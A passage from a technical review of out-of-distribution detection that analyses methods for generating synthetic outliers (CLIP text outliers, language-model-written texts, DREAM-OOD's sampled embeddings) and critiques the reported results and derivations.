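To explain why training on text should work for images, Lee, Mok and colleagues prove a theorem that assumes outlier texts are, on average, closer to outlier images than to ID images, and ID texts are closer to ID images. The best text classifier then scores an input by subtracting its similarity to the average ID text from its similarity to the average outlier text, so outlier images score higher on average than ID images. For example, suppose the average outlier image has a similarity of 0.30 to the outlier text and 0.15 to the ID text, and the average ID image has similarities of 0.25 and 0.20. The outlier image scores 0.15 and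 the ID image scores 0.05.

The theorem's corollary also puts the two averages on opposite sides of zero, which doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. In this example both differences are positive, and a threshold of zero would flag the average ID image. The mistake is mostly harmless for OOD detection, because users set the threshold using ID images. But the result concerns only averages, so it doesn't limit how much the individual images overlap.

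On ImageNet-1K, HFTT is the weakest of the four methods that aren't given the test classes. All the results below come from CLIP image encoders of the same size.

| Method | Outlier text | FPR95 without it | FPR95 with it | AUROC with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HFTT | Ten vectors trained on 370,000 words | 41.25 | 33.33 | 91.76 |
| EOE | 500 names from GPT-3.5 | 42.77 | 30.09 | 92.96 |
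| NegLabel | 10,000 WordNet words | 43.93 | 25.40 | 94.21 |
| OLE | 200 prototypes | 31.10 | 24.12 | 94.51 |

OLE has the best final result, but NegLabel gains the most from its outlier text. DREAM-OOD's main results are for ImageNet-100, so they don't belong in the same ranking.

HFTT compares better with NegLabel on images other than ordinary photographs. With seven skin diseases as the known classes, HFTT wrongly accepted 13.72% of the images from a pathology collection and 4.95% of those from a set of tissue slides, compared with 37.44% and 48.07% for NegLabel. HFTT used disease descriptions written by GPT-4, but it was still ahead without them. Another test was to recognise hateful images, defined only by a list of hateful phrases, so no hateful images had to be collected for training. Averaged over five sets of harmless images, HFTT mistook 2.30% for hateful ones and NegLabel 4.49%.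 (The paper reports 1.83% for HFTT, but that average leaves out NINCO, the fifth set.)

### Words, descriptions or captions

Park, Mok and colleagues had already proposed training with textual outliers in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (2023). They compared single words, chosen with the help of ID images, with descriptions from a language model and captions from an image-captioning model. Lee, Mok and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tried all three as training text for HFTT. They averaged FPR95 over the usual four OOD sets and NINCO:

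| Training text | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on NINCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 47.65 | 73.26 |
| 370,000 words in prompts | 40.69 | 70.15 |
| Words chosen with ID images | 40.96 | 69.07 |
| Descriptions | 41.98 | 70.36 |
| Generated captions | 49.13 | 76.25 |
| Captions from the web | 61.03 | 89.30 |

(The paper prints an average of 47.65% for web captions too, but that is MCM's average. The five figures in the row average 61.03%.)

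Longer text was no better than single words, and captions were worse than using no outliers. A caption often mentions several things, some of which may be known classes, so treating the whole caption as an outlier may teach the detector to reject those classes. The comparison covers only these texts and only HFTT, and a different training method might make better use of captions. None of the texts helped much on NINCO, where the unknown classes are closest to the known ones.

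### The gap between text and images

CLIP's training pulls each image closer to its own caption than to other captions, but it doesn't require the two to coincide. Jiang and colleagues give typical similarities of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73 degrees) for an image and a matching text, and about 0.1 (84 degrees) for a mismatch. Even an accurate name is therefore far from its image. Two names can be much closer to each other; in one test, Cao and colleagues had to discard proposed names whose similarity to a class name exceeded 0.85.

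Texts and images therefore occupy separate parts of the shared space, which is known as the modality gap. A detector can still compare how well two names fit an image. But a name's embedding doesn't lie where the images of that thing do, and the distance between two names is only a rough guide to how different their images look. HFTT's vectors are less constrained, because training can move them away from the embeddings of actual words.

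Cao and colleagues also measured how well the detector would do with the true names of the unknown classes. This separates the difficulty of finding the right names from the difficulty of matching them to images:

| Known and unknown classes | FPR95, class names only | EOE | True outlier names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small sets of ImageNet classes | 11.20 | 9.07 | 0.20 |
| Foods | 43.38 | 37.95 | 11.34 |
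| Pet breeds | 63.92 | 52.55 | 29.17 |
| Car models | 83.99 | 76.83 | 58.31 |
| Bird species | 83.58 | 74.74 | 61.23 |

Most of the remaining error on foods comes from not having the right names, so a better list could remove much of it. On birds, the detector accepts 61% of the unknown species even when it has every name, because this version of CLIP doesn't reliably connect the names with the small differences in plumage between species.

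Other differences have no name of their own, such as the boundary of the hen examples in a particular training set. OLE's mixed prototypes can lie at such boundaries, and they lowered FPR95 by 2.4 points. But vectors without words aren't always better, since NegLabel's 10,000 ordinary words outperformed HFTT's ten learned vectors by eight points on ImageNet-1K.

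## Outliers written by language models for text classifiers

For a text classifier, a language model can write the outliers directly, without an image generator to interpret the prompt or a CLIP model to match names to photographs. Unlike the names in the previous section, these texts serve as training examples. Text should be the easiest case for specifying outliers in words, so a failure here would strongly support Du and colleagues' claim about prompts.

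### Three outliers for a bank

Suppose a bank's chatbot sorts queries into three intents: reporting a lost card, checking a balance and transferring money. The bank asks a language model for queries that fit none of them, and gets these:

| Query | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "How long should I roast a chicken?" | Far outlier: it has nothing to do with banking |
| "Can I add my sister to my account?" | Near outlier: it sounds like the bank's other queries but fits none of the three intents |
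| "I'm on holiday in Spain and can't find my card" | Failed outlier: the model was aiming for a travel query, but the customer is reporting a lost card |

Training on the chicken query changes the classifier little if its confidence there is already low. The query about the sister is more useful, because many balance queries contain the word "account" and the classifier has to learn that the word alone doesn't make something a balance query. Training on the Spanish query as an outlier would lower the classifier's confidence on genuine reports of lost cards.

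Anyone who knows the three intents can spot the failed outlier by reading it, but this gets harder as the list of intents grows. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) describes a dataset with 150 intents. Crowd workers wrote the queries, and they produced failed outliers too. Only about 69% of the queries they wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope, and finding the others took expert knowledge of the intents.

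*Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (Li, 2024) reports that classifiers also had more trouble with near outliers than with general out-of-scope queries, and that training on near outliers improved detection of both.

*DROID* (2025) makes outliers for an intent classifier without generating any text. It takes the embeddings of two queries with different intents and picks a random point on the line between them. The mixing weight is uniform between 0 and 1, so about a fifth of the points lie within 10% of the line's length from one of the two real queries. Some of these may fail as outliers, and nobody can find them by reading because the points have no text.

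### Contrastive novelty-augmented learning

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, generate outliers in two steps. They first give GPT-3 an instruction such as "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by the known labels, and collect the labels it adds. They use a thesaurus to remove synonyms of known labels. They also remove the true names of the unknown classes in the test set, in case GPT-3 had seen the dataset in training.

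In the second step, a smaller model, GPT-J, receives one labelled example from each known class, followed by a new label such as "entertainment", and generates a text for the new label. Repeating this produces 100,000 outliers.

The classifier then trains with a loss that compares confidences. If $c(x)$ is the largest softmax probability for a text $x$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID},\; x' \sim \text{outlier}}\left[\max\left(0,\ c(x') - c(x)\right)\right]$$

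with $\lambda = 1$. The second term penalises an outlier only when the classifier is more confident about it than about the ID text paired with it.

As a result, this loss penalizes failed outliers less than the uniform loss from outlier exposure does. Suppose a classifier gives a failed outlier a probability of 97% for one of four classes and 1% for each of the others. The uniform loss is 3.46, far above its minimum of 1.39, so training pushes the classifier strongly towards equal probabilities. The contrastive term is 0.02 if the paired ID text has a confidence of 95%, and zero if that text has a confidence of 97% or more.

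This tolerance is necessary because many of the outliers belong to known classes. Xu, Ren and Jia read 400 of the outliers written for AGNews, a set of news stories in four classes, with each class in turn held out as the unknown one. Only 41% came from a new class, and 50.5% belonged to a known class. Since 82% of the labels were new, GPT-J was often failing to follow them. For example, with science and technology held out, it received the label "technology" but wrote about Yahoo Japan buying a majority stake in another company, which is a story for the known business class.

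TREC-10 sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. Some of its known classes are as broad as "entity", and 52% of the labels generated for the outliers fell within a known class. The dataset also has only about 2,800 training questions, against 100,000 outliers. Training on these outliers with the uniform loss cut accuracy on the known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%. With the contrastive loss, accuracy was 96.4%.

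### Where the generated texts fall short

The full evaluation covers 14 splits of four datasets. Besides the news stories and questions, the classifiers sorted tweets by emotion and sentences by the relation they express between two entities. These are the average AUROCs:

| Outliers | Loss | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary | 71.1 |
| Wikipedia text | Contrastive | 74.1 |
| Generated from an instruction alone | Contrastive | 74.6 |
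| Generated after seeing training examples | Contrastive | 77.9 |
| Generated from new labels and training examples | Uniform | 76.0 |
| Generated from new labels and training examples | Contrastive | 79.4 |
| Generated from the true labels of the unknown classes | Contrastive | 80.6 |
| Real texts from the unknown classes | Contrastive | 88.0 |
| Real texts from the unknown classes | Uniform | 96.7 |

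Outliers generated from only an instruction, such as a request for a news headline, worked about as well as unrelated Wikipedia text. Showing the language model training examples added 3.3 points, and asking it for new labels added another 1.5. Much of the specification therefore came from examples rather than descriptions, even for text.

Using the true names of the unknown classes added only another 1.2 points, while replacing the generated texts with real ones added 7.4 more. Most of the shortfall therefore came from generating texts for a given class name rather than from guessing the right class. Larger generators tended to give better results in these experiments, and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, is small by current standards, so a newer model would probably close some of that gap.

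In the two rows for real texts, where every outlier is genuine, the uniform loss does much better than the contrastive loss, which tolerates failed outliers. It reaches 96.7% against 88.0%, with only a small drop in accuracy. It does better even with the generated news stories, with an AUROC of 85.5% against 82.6%, while accuracy falls by about half a point. Removing failed outliers before training might therefore help more than tolerating them. Xu, Ren and Jia filter the labels but don't check whether each finished text belongs to a known class.

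The average also includes a near-total failure on relations between entities, where AUROC rose only from 46.3% to 50.9%, barely above chance. For emotions, it rose from 85.0% to 93.4%. Training with the uniform loss on real texts from the unknown relations reached 89.0%, so better outliers from the language model could have helped there.

### Prompts that describe the test data

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, presented at ICLR, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) obtain much stronger results. They cover toxicity detection, sentiment classification and two tasks from language model development: training a reward model, which scores a model's answers, and detecting misaligned output. A language model writes the outliers, so the method needs no outside source of out-of-distribution data. The classifier has a third output for outliers, in addition to the outputs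 for its two known classes.

Across nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the synthetic outliers greatly lower the false positive rate compared with the baselines, in some cases to zero. Abbas and colleagues also compare them with real outlier data, which can't improve on the synthetic outliers where the rate is already zero.

But the prompts describe the kind of text that appears in the test, such as maths problems or film reviews. A toxicity classifier trained on synthetic maths problems is directly prepared for real ones, which are easy to tell apart from the text it normally classifies anyway. In this respect, the experiment is similar to giving CLIP the names of the outlier classes. It is good evidence that a language model can write usable examples of a named domain, but much weaker evidence that it can anticipate a domain nobody has thought of.

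### Outliers for networks of texts

A text-attributed graph is a network, such as a set of papers linked by citations, in which every node has a text. A graph neural network classifies each paper using its text and its neighbours' texts. An outlier here is a new paper on an unknown topic, and it needs links to the existing papers as well as a title and abstract.

Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via LLM-Guided Outlier Generation for Text-attributed Graph*, found that a language model without guidance tends to choose topics too far from the known ones. Their method, LLMGuard, asks GPT-4o for three topics per known class that are related to it but belong to a different category. It then shows GPT-4o one of these topics and the texts of a real paper and its neighbours. GPT-4o writes a new title and abstract and rates how strongly the new paper would be connected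 to each of the others. Small networks trained on such ratings fill in the remaining links.

The table gives AUROC and FPR95 for two citation networks. Cora has seven topics, three of them unknown to the classifier, and Arxiv has 40 topics, 29 of them unknown.

| Outliers | Cora: AUROC / FPR95 | Arxiv: AUROC / FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected | 92.74 / 32.96 | 74.40 / 78.28 |
| Written without guidance | 94.32 / 29.40 | 74.82 / 76.90 |
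| Related topics, one real paper shown | 95.13 / 18.31 | 75.56 / 75.67 |
| Related topics, neighbouring papers also shown | 96.09 / 23.14 | 76.56 / 74.17 |

Asking for related topics helps on both networks. This is a rare direct comparison of near and far outliers specified in words. The gains are modest on Arxiv, where every version still accepts about three quarters of the unknown papers. Showing the neighbouring papers raises AUROC on both networks but worsens FPR95 on Cora by almost five points, a reversal that Lv and colleagues don't discuss.

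Related topics can also be too close to the known ones. In their prompt's example, "data mining" is an outlier for "machine learning", but many papers are about both. A separate problem on Cora is that a request for topics related to the four known ones could easily return some of the three unknown ones, because all seven come from the same small field.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Exposure with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini the true names of the unknown topics and asked for ten papers on each. They also tried having it pick outliers from 200 unlabelled papers already in the graph. For this it received only the names of the known topics, and it labelled a paper "none" if it fitted none of them. The AUROCs were:

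| Outliers | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Wiki-CS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.73 | 76.54 | 59.54 | 89.15 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 92.21 | 79.56 | 79.08 | 90.02 |
| Picked by GPT-4o-mini | 92.64 | 81.07 | 89.85 | 90.14 |
| Real, with human labels | 93.71 | 81.80 | 88.52 | 90.48 |

Training on the written papers gives between half and two thirds of the improvement from real outliers. For Xu, Ren and Jia, the figure is 56% with true labels and the contrastive loss. In both studies, which used quite different classifiers and language models, having the name of an unknown class therefore helped a good deal, though clearly less than having examples of it.

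Very few texts can be enough to improve detection. In Pubmed, all the papers are about diabetes, and the unknown topic is one of three branches of the research. Two papers written by a language model raised AUROC from 59.5% to 66.9%, and twenty raised it to 80.4%.

On all four datasets, having a language model pick outliers from unlabelled papers worked better than having it write them, even though the model wasn't given the names of the unknown topics and made many mistakes. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a paper was OOD 84% of the time on Pubmed and 72% to 75% of the time on the other datasets. Picking has an advantage because the unlabelled papers include the classes that the detector will meet. Both methods used some real outliers in the validation data for deciding when to stop training, although Xu, Yao and colleagues describe the methods as needing none for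 training.

According to *Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), outliers written from the known class names avoid overlap with the known classes but are often unrealistic, while picked outliers are realistic but may belong to them. However, half of the generated news stories belonged to known classes, which suggests that written outliers can overlap too. The paper's method clusters similar unlabelled texts, asks a language model about a few texts near the centre of each cluster, and checks for agreement before treating any as outliers. The paper reports FPR95 at least 5% lower than with earlier methods based on language models. *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to find real outliers instead of relying on synthetic ones.

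### Why images are harder

Descriptions produced useful outliers for text, including near ones. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about prompts, that no description can produce a useful outlier. The result might not hold for images, for several reasons.

A bank query's class depends on its meaning, which words can specify well. Differences in plumage are harder to describe, and in the tests by Cao and colleagues, CLIP missed most of the unknown birds even when it was given their names.

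A language model can also imitate the style of training examples included in its prompt. A text-only prompt gives an image generator no such examples, so its pictures may differ from the training photographs in lighting, framing or resolution as well as in content. The classifier could then learn to reject images based on the generator's style. The closest equivalent for images is to generate outliers starting from real photographs.

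The text experiments by Xu, Ren and Jia and by Lv and colleagues also don't compare prompts with sampled embeddings, the comparison that matters most for DREAM-OOD. Such a test would sample embeddings at the edge of the training data, decode them into sentences, and train one classifier on those sentences and another on prompted ones. Their prompted outliers worked better than none, and in the graph experiments better than collected ones, but sampled embeddings might have worked better still.

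## Aligning image embeddings with text embeddings: DREAM-OOD

Prompts and sampled embeddings have been compared for images, though not for text, and DREAM-OOD supplies the sampled embeddings. It uses the sampling rule of NPOS and adds an image generator that turns each sampled vector into a picture. Text vectors normally guide Stable Diffusion, and features from an ordinary image classifier can't replace them because the classifier and the text encoder learned their coordinates separately. Du and colleagues therefore start by training an image encoder whose outputs align with the text encoder's vectors for the class names.

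### Training the image encoder

For each known class $y$, the text encoder supplies a token embedding $\mathcal{T}(y)$, which stays fixed. The image encoder $h_\theta$ turns a training image into a vector of the same size and scales it to length 1, giving $z = h_\theta(x)/\lVert h_\theta(x)\rVert$. The loss is the usual softmax loss for a classifier, with dot products in place of logits:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z/t\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp\left(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z/t\right)}\right]$$

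Here $C$ is the number of classes and the temperature $t$ is 0.1.

Suppose the embedding of a hen photograph has a cosine of 0.8 with the vector for "hen" and 0.3 with the vector for "jellyfish". Dividing by the temperature, 0.1, gives exponents of 8 and 3, so the probability of "hen" is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. At a temperature of 1, the same cosines would give a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47.

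The temperature matters even more with a hundred classes. If the other 99 class names all had a cosine of 0.3 with the photograph, the probability of "hen" would be 0.60 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.016 at a temperature of 1. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 no encoder could raise the probability above 0.07.

(Dot products equal cosines only if the token embeddings also have length 1. The theory behind the loss assumes this, and Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, reuse the loss and describe the trained encoder as a cosine classifier.)

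### The von Mises–Fisher reading

Du and colleagues interpret the loss through the von Mises–Fisher distribution. For class $c$, its density on the sphere is

$$p(z \mid c) = Z(\kappa)\exp\left(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z\right)$$

where $\mu_c$ is the unit vector at the centre of the class, $\kappa$ controls how tightly the class clusters around it, and $Z(\kappa)$ makes the density integrate to one. If every class has the same $\kappa$ and is equally common, $Z(\kappa)$ cancels in Bayes' rule, and the probability of class $c$ given $z$ is

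$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{\exp\left(\kappa\,\mu_c^\top z\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\kappa\,\mu_j^\top z\right)}$$

This is the softmax in the loss, with the token embeddings as class centres and $\kappa = 1/t = 10$. Du and colleagues conclude that training maximises the likelihood of these distributions and so produces compact clusters.

That is slightly overstated. Minimising the loss maximises the probability of the class given the embedding, not the likelihood of the embedding given the class. Suppose the vectors for "hen" and "jellyfish" have a cosine of 0.5. If a hen photograph's embedding coincides with the "hen" vector, its cosines with the two vectors are 1 and 0.5, and the probability of "hen" is 0.993. If its cosines are 0.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.99995. The loss is therefore lower for an embedding 60 degrees away from its class name than for an exact match, because moving away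 from "jellyfish" counts as much as moving towards "hen". The von Mises–Fisher likelihood would be highest at the exact match.

Setting $\kappa = 10$ doesn't produce compact clusters either. Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses 768-dimensional vectors, and in that many dimensions a von Mises–Fisher distribution with this $\kappa$ is almost uniform over the sphere, with samples having an average cosine similarity of about 0.013 to the centre. An average of 0.8 would take a $\kappa$ of roughly 1,700. The embeddings that Du and colleagues plot do form tight clusters, so the distribution explains the form of the loss but not how concentrated the classes become.

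### Why a vector with no word can become an image

If the vector for "hen" in the prompt "A high-quality photo of a hen" is replaced with any other vector of the same dimension, the generator will still produce an image. Both textual inversion and DREAM-OOD rely on this. Textual inversion fits its vector using the generator itself, but DREAM-OOD takes its vectors from an image encoder trained without the generator, so they have to be made compatible with it in some other way.

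Training uses the class names to align image embeddings with text embeddings, so the embedding of a hen photograph points roughly towards the vector from which the generator draws hens. The same holds for the other 99 classes. If the generator responds smoothly to changes in its input, a vector slightly away from the embeddings of hen photographs should produce something related to a hen but not quite a hen, without anyone having to name it. The sampled vector replaces only the class name in the prompt, so the rest of the text still influences the image.

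The loss depends on $z$ only through its dot products with the token embeddings of the 100 class names. These embeddings span at most 100 of the space's 768 dimensions. In the remaining 668 or more, training does not relate an image's features to what the generator would produce.

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, similarly object that nothing ensures that the learned embeddings match the generator's input space. The generator may produce a strange picture from an embedding that is typical of its class in the encoder's embedding space, or an ordinary hen from an outlier embedding. The 60-degree example shows one way this could happen, since the encoder can reach a nearly perfect loss with embeddings far from any vector the text encoder would produce for a hen.

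### From an isolated embedding to a training outlier

Once the encoder is trained, DREAM-OOD samples outlier embeddings the same way NPOS does. It starts from isolated training embeddings, adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, and keeps the candidates farthest from the training data.

The chosen vector $v$ doesn't have the length of a token embedding, so the implementation rescales it. Du and colleagues describe this as multiplying $v$ by the norm of the original token embedding. That gives the right length only if $v$ already has length 1, so the procedure presumably normalises it first. Stable Diffusion v1.4 then generates an image with $v$ in place of the class name's vector. Repeating this 1,000 times per class gives 100,000 outliers for each test bed.

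DREAM-OOD trains a new ResNet-34 classifier on the real images and the outliers together. The training uses the logistic energy loss from VOS, with a weight $\beta$ of 1.0 on ImageNet-100 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100.

The encoder only helps generate the images, and the final classifier has its own feature space. An outlier just outside the training data in the encoder's space may therefore be much closer to that data, or much farther from it, in the classifier's space. Decoding to images has this drawback, but it produces outliers that people can inspect and that train every layer of the classifier.

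On ImageNet-100, DREAM-OOD takes about 26.8 hours: 8.2 to train the encoder, 10.1 to generate the images and 8.5 to train the final classifier. NPOS takes 8.4 hours, and training a classifier with no outliers takes 8.2.

### How near the sampled embeddings are

Du and colleagues use a $\sigma^2$ of 0.03 on ImageNet-100 and call it mild. For a single coordinate, that is a standard deviation of 0.17, which sounds small next to a vector of length 1. But the noise affects all 768 coordinates, and its total length is about

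$$\sqrt{768 \times 0.03} \approx 4.8$$

The noise is nearly five times as long as the embedding it is added to. The sum points about 78 degrees away from the original embedding, where 90 degrees would mean the two are unrelated. Rescaling the sum does not change this angle.

The experiments may have used less noise than this. The formula treats 0.03 as a variance, but if the code multiplied standard Gaussian noise by 0.03, then 0.03 would be the standard deviation and the noise vector would have a length of only 0.83. The table compares these two interpretations for three settings that Du and colleagues tried on ImageNet-100, including one for generating ID images.

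| Setting | What the images were like | As a variance: noise length, angle | As a standard deviation: noise length, angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | Useful as extra images of the known class | 2.8, 70° | 0.28, 15° |
| 0.03 | Best outliers | 4.8, 78° | 0.83, 40° |
| 0.2 | Far from the known class | 12.4, 85° | 5.5, 80° |

The standard-deviation column looks more natural because good training images are close to real ones and far outliers are almost at right angles to them. In the variance column, all three results fall within a 15-degree range.

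That doesn't rule out a variance, because noise in so many dimensions preserves more of the class than the angle suggests. The hen photograph has cosines of 0.8 with "hen" and 0.3 with "jellyfish", and the two names have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Noise with a variance of 0.03 typically changes the gap of 0.5 between the photograph's two dot products by about 0.17, so the sampled vector remains closer to "hen" in 99.8% of draws. Since the hundred class names span at most 100 directions, on average at least 87% of the noise's squared length falls in directions unrelated to any of the names, where the alignment loss has no effect.

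If 0.03 is a variance, the samples lie far from every training embedding, in directions the encoder hardly uses, and lean only weakly towards their class, so "near the boundary" describes them poorly. The image generated from such a vector depends mainly on the generator.

The choice among candidates and the choice of starting point would also matter less than they seem to. Candidates around one starting point would differ in k-NN distance mostly because some had longer noise vectors, and rescaling removes differences in length. Two training embeddings 0.5 apart would lead to vectors only about 0.1 apart, on average, after scaling to length 1. With the smaller noise, both choices would have a real effect.

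### Results on the two test beds

The ImageNet-100 comparison below splits the results by OOD set and adds ReAct, a post hoc scoring method that caps unusually large activations before computing the energy.

| FPR95 on ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, no outliers | 32.50 | 50.80 | 47.60 | 63.80 | 48.68 | 89.46 |
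| ReAct, no outliers | 22.40 | 45.10 | 37.90 | 59.30 | 41.17 | 91.64 |
| NPOS | 53.84 | 59.66 | 53.54 | 8.98 | 44.00 | 89.04 |
| DREAM-OOD | 24.10 | 39.87 | 36.88 | 53.99 | 38.76 | 92.02 |

DREAM-OOD improves on the energy score by about ten points, with similar gains on all four sets. The gains from NPOS are much less even, and their average depends on Textures. With DREAM-OOD, accuracy on the known classes falls only slightly, from 87.64% without outliers to 87.54%.

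DREAM-OOD beats ReAct by only 2.4 points of FPR95 and 0.4 of AUROC, though, and ReAct needs no outliers or generator. Du and colleagues single out Places, where they report an improvement of 19.79 points over NPOS, which they treat as the best baseline. But NPOS is one of the weaker baselines on Places, and the improvement over ReAct there is 5.2 points.

On CIFAR-100 the gain is far larger, and even the best method without outliers is well behind, with an FPR95 of 65.72%.

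| FPR95 on CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, no outliers | 84.90 | 82.05 | 81.75 | 73.55 | 78.70 | 80.19 | 77.07 |
| NPOS | 11.14 | 79.08 | 56.27 | 51.72 | 35.20 | 46.68 | 85.90 |
| DREAM-OOD | 58.75 | 70.85 | 24.25 | 1.10 | 46.60 | 40.31 | 90.15 |

The detector accepts 1% of the images in iSUN and 71% of those in Places365, although both sets consist of photographs of scenes. The gap may come from how the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, since their content can hardly explain it.

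Doorenbos and colleagues have evidence for this. They trained on CIFAR-100 with outliers from DREAM-OOD's embeddings and changed only how they shrank the generated images, from copying the nearest pixel to blending neighbouring ones. FPR95 fell from 48.8% to 33.5%, a drop more than twice the difference between DREAM-OOD and NPOS in the table.

The appendix also compares DREAM-OOD with real outliers on CIFAR-100. Du and colleagues report that training with 300,000 random real images that show none of the known classes gives an FPR95 of 54.32% and an AUROC of 91.34%. They conclude that 100,000 synthetic outliers can match or outperform real ones. The synthetic outliers are 14 points better on FPR95 and about one point worse on AUROC, so they mostly help at the usual threshold. Random images are a weak baseline for a method designed to generate outliers near the edge of the data. Outliers mined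 from the same collection, as in POEM, would have been a stronger baseline.

The same method can generate extra ID images if it starts from embeddings with small k-NN distances and adds less noise. Du and colleagues call this variant DREAM-ID. Adding these images to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool standard classifiers, from 8.69% to 12.13%.

### Variance, loss weight and number of neighbours

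Du and colleagues varied three settings on ImageNet-100 and measured AUROC. For the noise level $\sigma^2$, they tried 0.2 and values from 0.02 to 0.06. A mild value worked best, and 0.2 produced far outliers that did not help the classifier learn a compact boundary. In their pictures, images made from jellyfish and ladybird embeddings gradually stop looking like those animals as the noise grows.

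This is some evidence that near outliers are more useful than far ones, since the generator and the number of images stay fixed. The comparison is less well controlled than the mining experiment by Chen and colleagues, because noise changes the quality of the images as well as their distance. A vector at right angles to everything the generator was trained on may produce an image that is neither a near outlier nor a natural photograph. Du and colleagues also don't report how many images at each setting still show the known class.

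Detection was best with a loss weight $\beta$ of 1.0 and got worse with much larger values. This is consistent with some of the outliers really being ID images, since a larger weight would then make the classifier less confident about more of its own classes. But a large weight could also harm detection with perfect outliers, because the outlier loss would dominate the classification loss.

Changing $k$ from 100 to 500 made little difference. ImageNet-100 has around 1,300 training images per class, so even the 500th neighbour usually belongs to the same class, and roughly the same embeddings probably count as isolated at every $k$ in that range. If the noise is as large as the variance reading implies, the choice of starting point would hardly matter. An experiment that started from random training embeddings instead of isolated ones would have tested whether it does, but Du and colleagues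 report none.

### Noise and interpolation between class names

A simpler way to get a vector that matches no word is to perturb the token embedding of a class name, which needs no image encoder. Du and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, noise that a network learned in order to push the outliers away from the ID features, and points between the embeddings of two class names, $\alpha\mathcal{T}(y_1) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{T}(y_2)$. They tuned the Gaussian noise over ten sizes and chose $\alpha = 0.5$ from nine values. Du repeats the ImageNet-100 figures in his thesis.

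| Source of the outliers | ImageNet-100: FPR95 / AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (energy score) | 48.68 / 89.46 | 80.19 / 77.07 |
| Gaussian noise on class names | 41.35 / 89.91 | 45.33 / 88.83 |
| Learned noise on class names | 42.48 / 91.45 | 48.05 / 87.72 |
| Midpoints between class names | 41.35 / 90.82 | 43.36 / 87.09 |
| DREAM-OOD | 38.76 / 92.02 | 40.31 / 90.15 |

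DREAM-OOD is the best on every measure. All three alternatives also have a lower FPR95 than images from the names of other classes.

Comparing DREAM-OOD with Gaussian noise isolates most of what the image encoder adds, because both methods perturb a vector at random and decode it with the same generator. Adding noise to the class-name embeddings achieves 74% of DREAM-OOD's reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-100 and 87% on CIFAR-100. Learning the text-conditioned latent space and sampling at its edge provide the remaining 2.6 and 5.0 points, respectively. The encoder also adds variety, because DREAM-OOD starts from many different photographs instead of one fixed point per class. Some of the remaining gain may come from this variety rather than from sampling near the edge.

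The generated images help explain the differences. According to Du and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise to a class name's embedding tends to produce either an ordinary image of the class or something far from it, with little in between. Learned noise produces images unrelated to the class. Training on these unrelated images still gives an AUROC of 91.45% on ImageNet-100, within 0.6 points of DREAM-OOD, so they seem to help the classifier a good deal in recognising the plant, scene and texture photographs in that test as outliers.

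When interpolation gives the generator a point halfway between two class names, it usually draws an ordinary member of one of the classes rather than a hybrid animal. Du and colleagues say that training on such images is therefore not effective, but in their own table, interpolation ties with Gaussian noise for the lowest FPR95 among the alternatives on ImageNet-100. It has the lowest of them outright on CIFAR-100, where it cuts the energy score's FPR95 almost in half.

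If most of the interpolated images are ID, training the classifier to reject them should have hurt its performance. Perhaps a minority of real outliers produced most of the gain. Or the classifier may have learned something other than the content of the images, such as traces left by the generator or by shrinking the images, which the CIFAR-100 test sets could partly share. To help decide between these explanations, one could generate plain pictures of the known classes from their names, train on them as outliers, and see whether detection still improves. Without this control, one can't tell how much of any gain in the table comes from showing the classifier unfamiliar things.

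### Words against noise in an object detector

None of these comparisons includes carefully worded prompts. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) did compare noise with descriptions, for an object detector with 20 known classes. It used a version of Stable Diffusion to repaint known objects in photographs, such as a dog or a bus, as outliers, and trained the detector with the same logistic energy loss.

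For the worded outliers, they wrote 20 prompts that combine a class name with unrealistic features, such as a transparent dog that seems both solid and liquid. For the others, they added Gaussian noise to the class name's embedding. They tried five standard deviations between 0.01 and 5 and used 2.5, which worked best. This value isn't comparable with DREAM-OOD's 0.03, because the effect of noise depends on the length of the vectors, and the two methods use different versions of the generator. The OOD images came from COCO, another collection of everyday photographs, excluding any that contained a known class.

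| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (energy score) | 56.89 | 83.69 |
| 20 worded prompts | 59.37 | 80.43 |
| Noise on class names | 65.03 | 79.27 |
| VOS | 47.77 | 89.00 |

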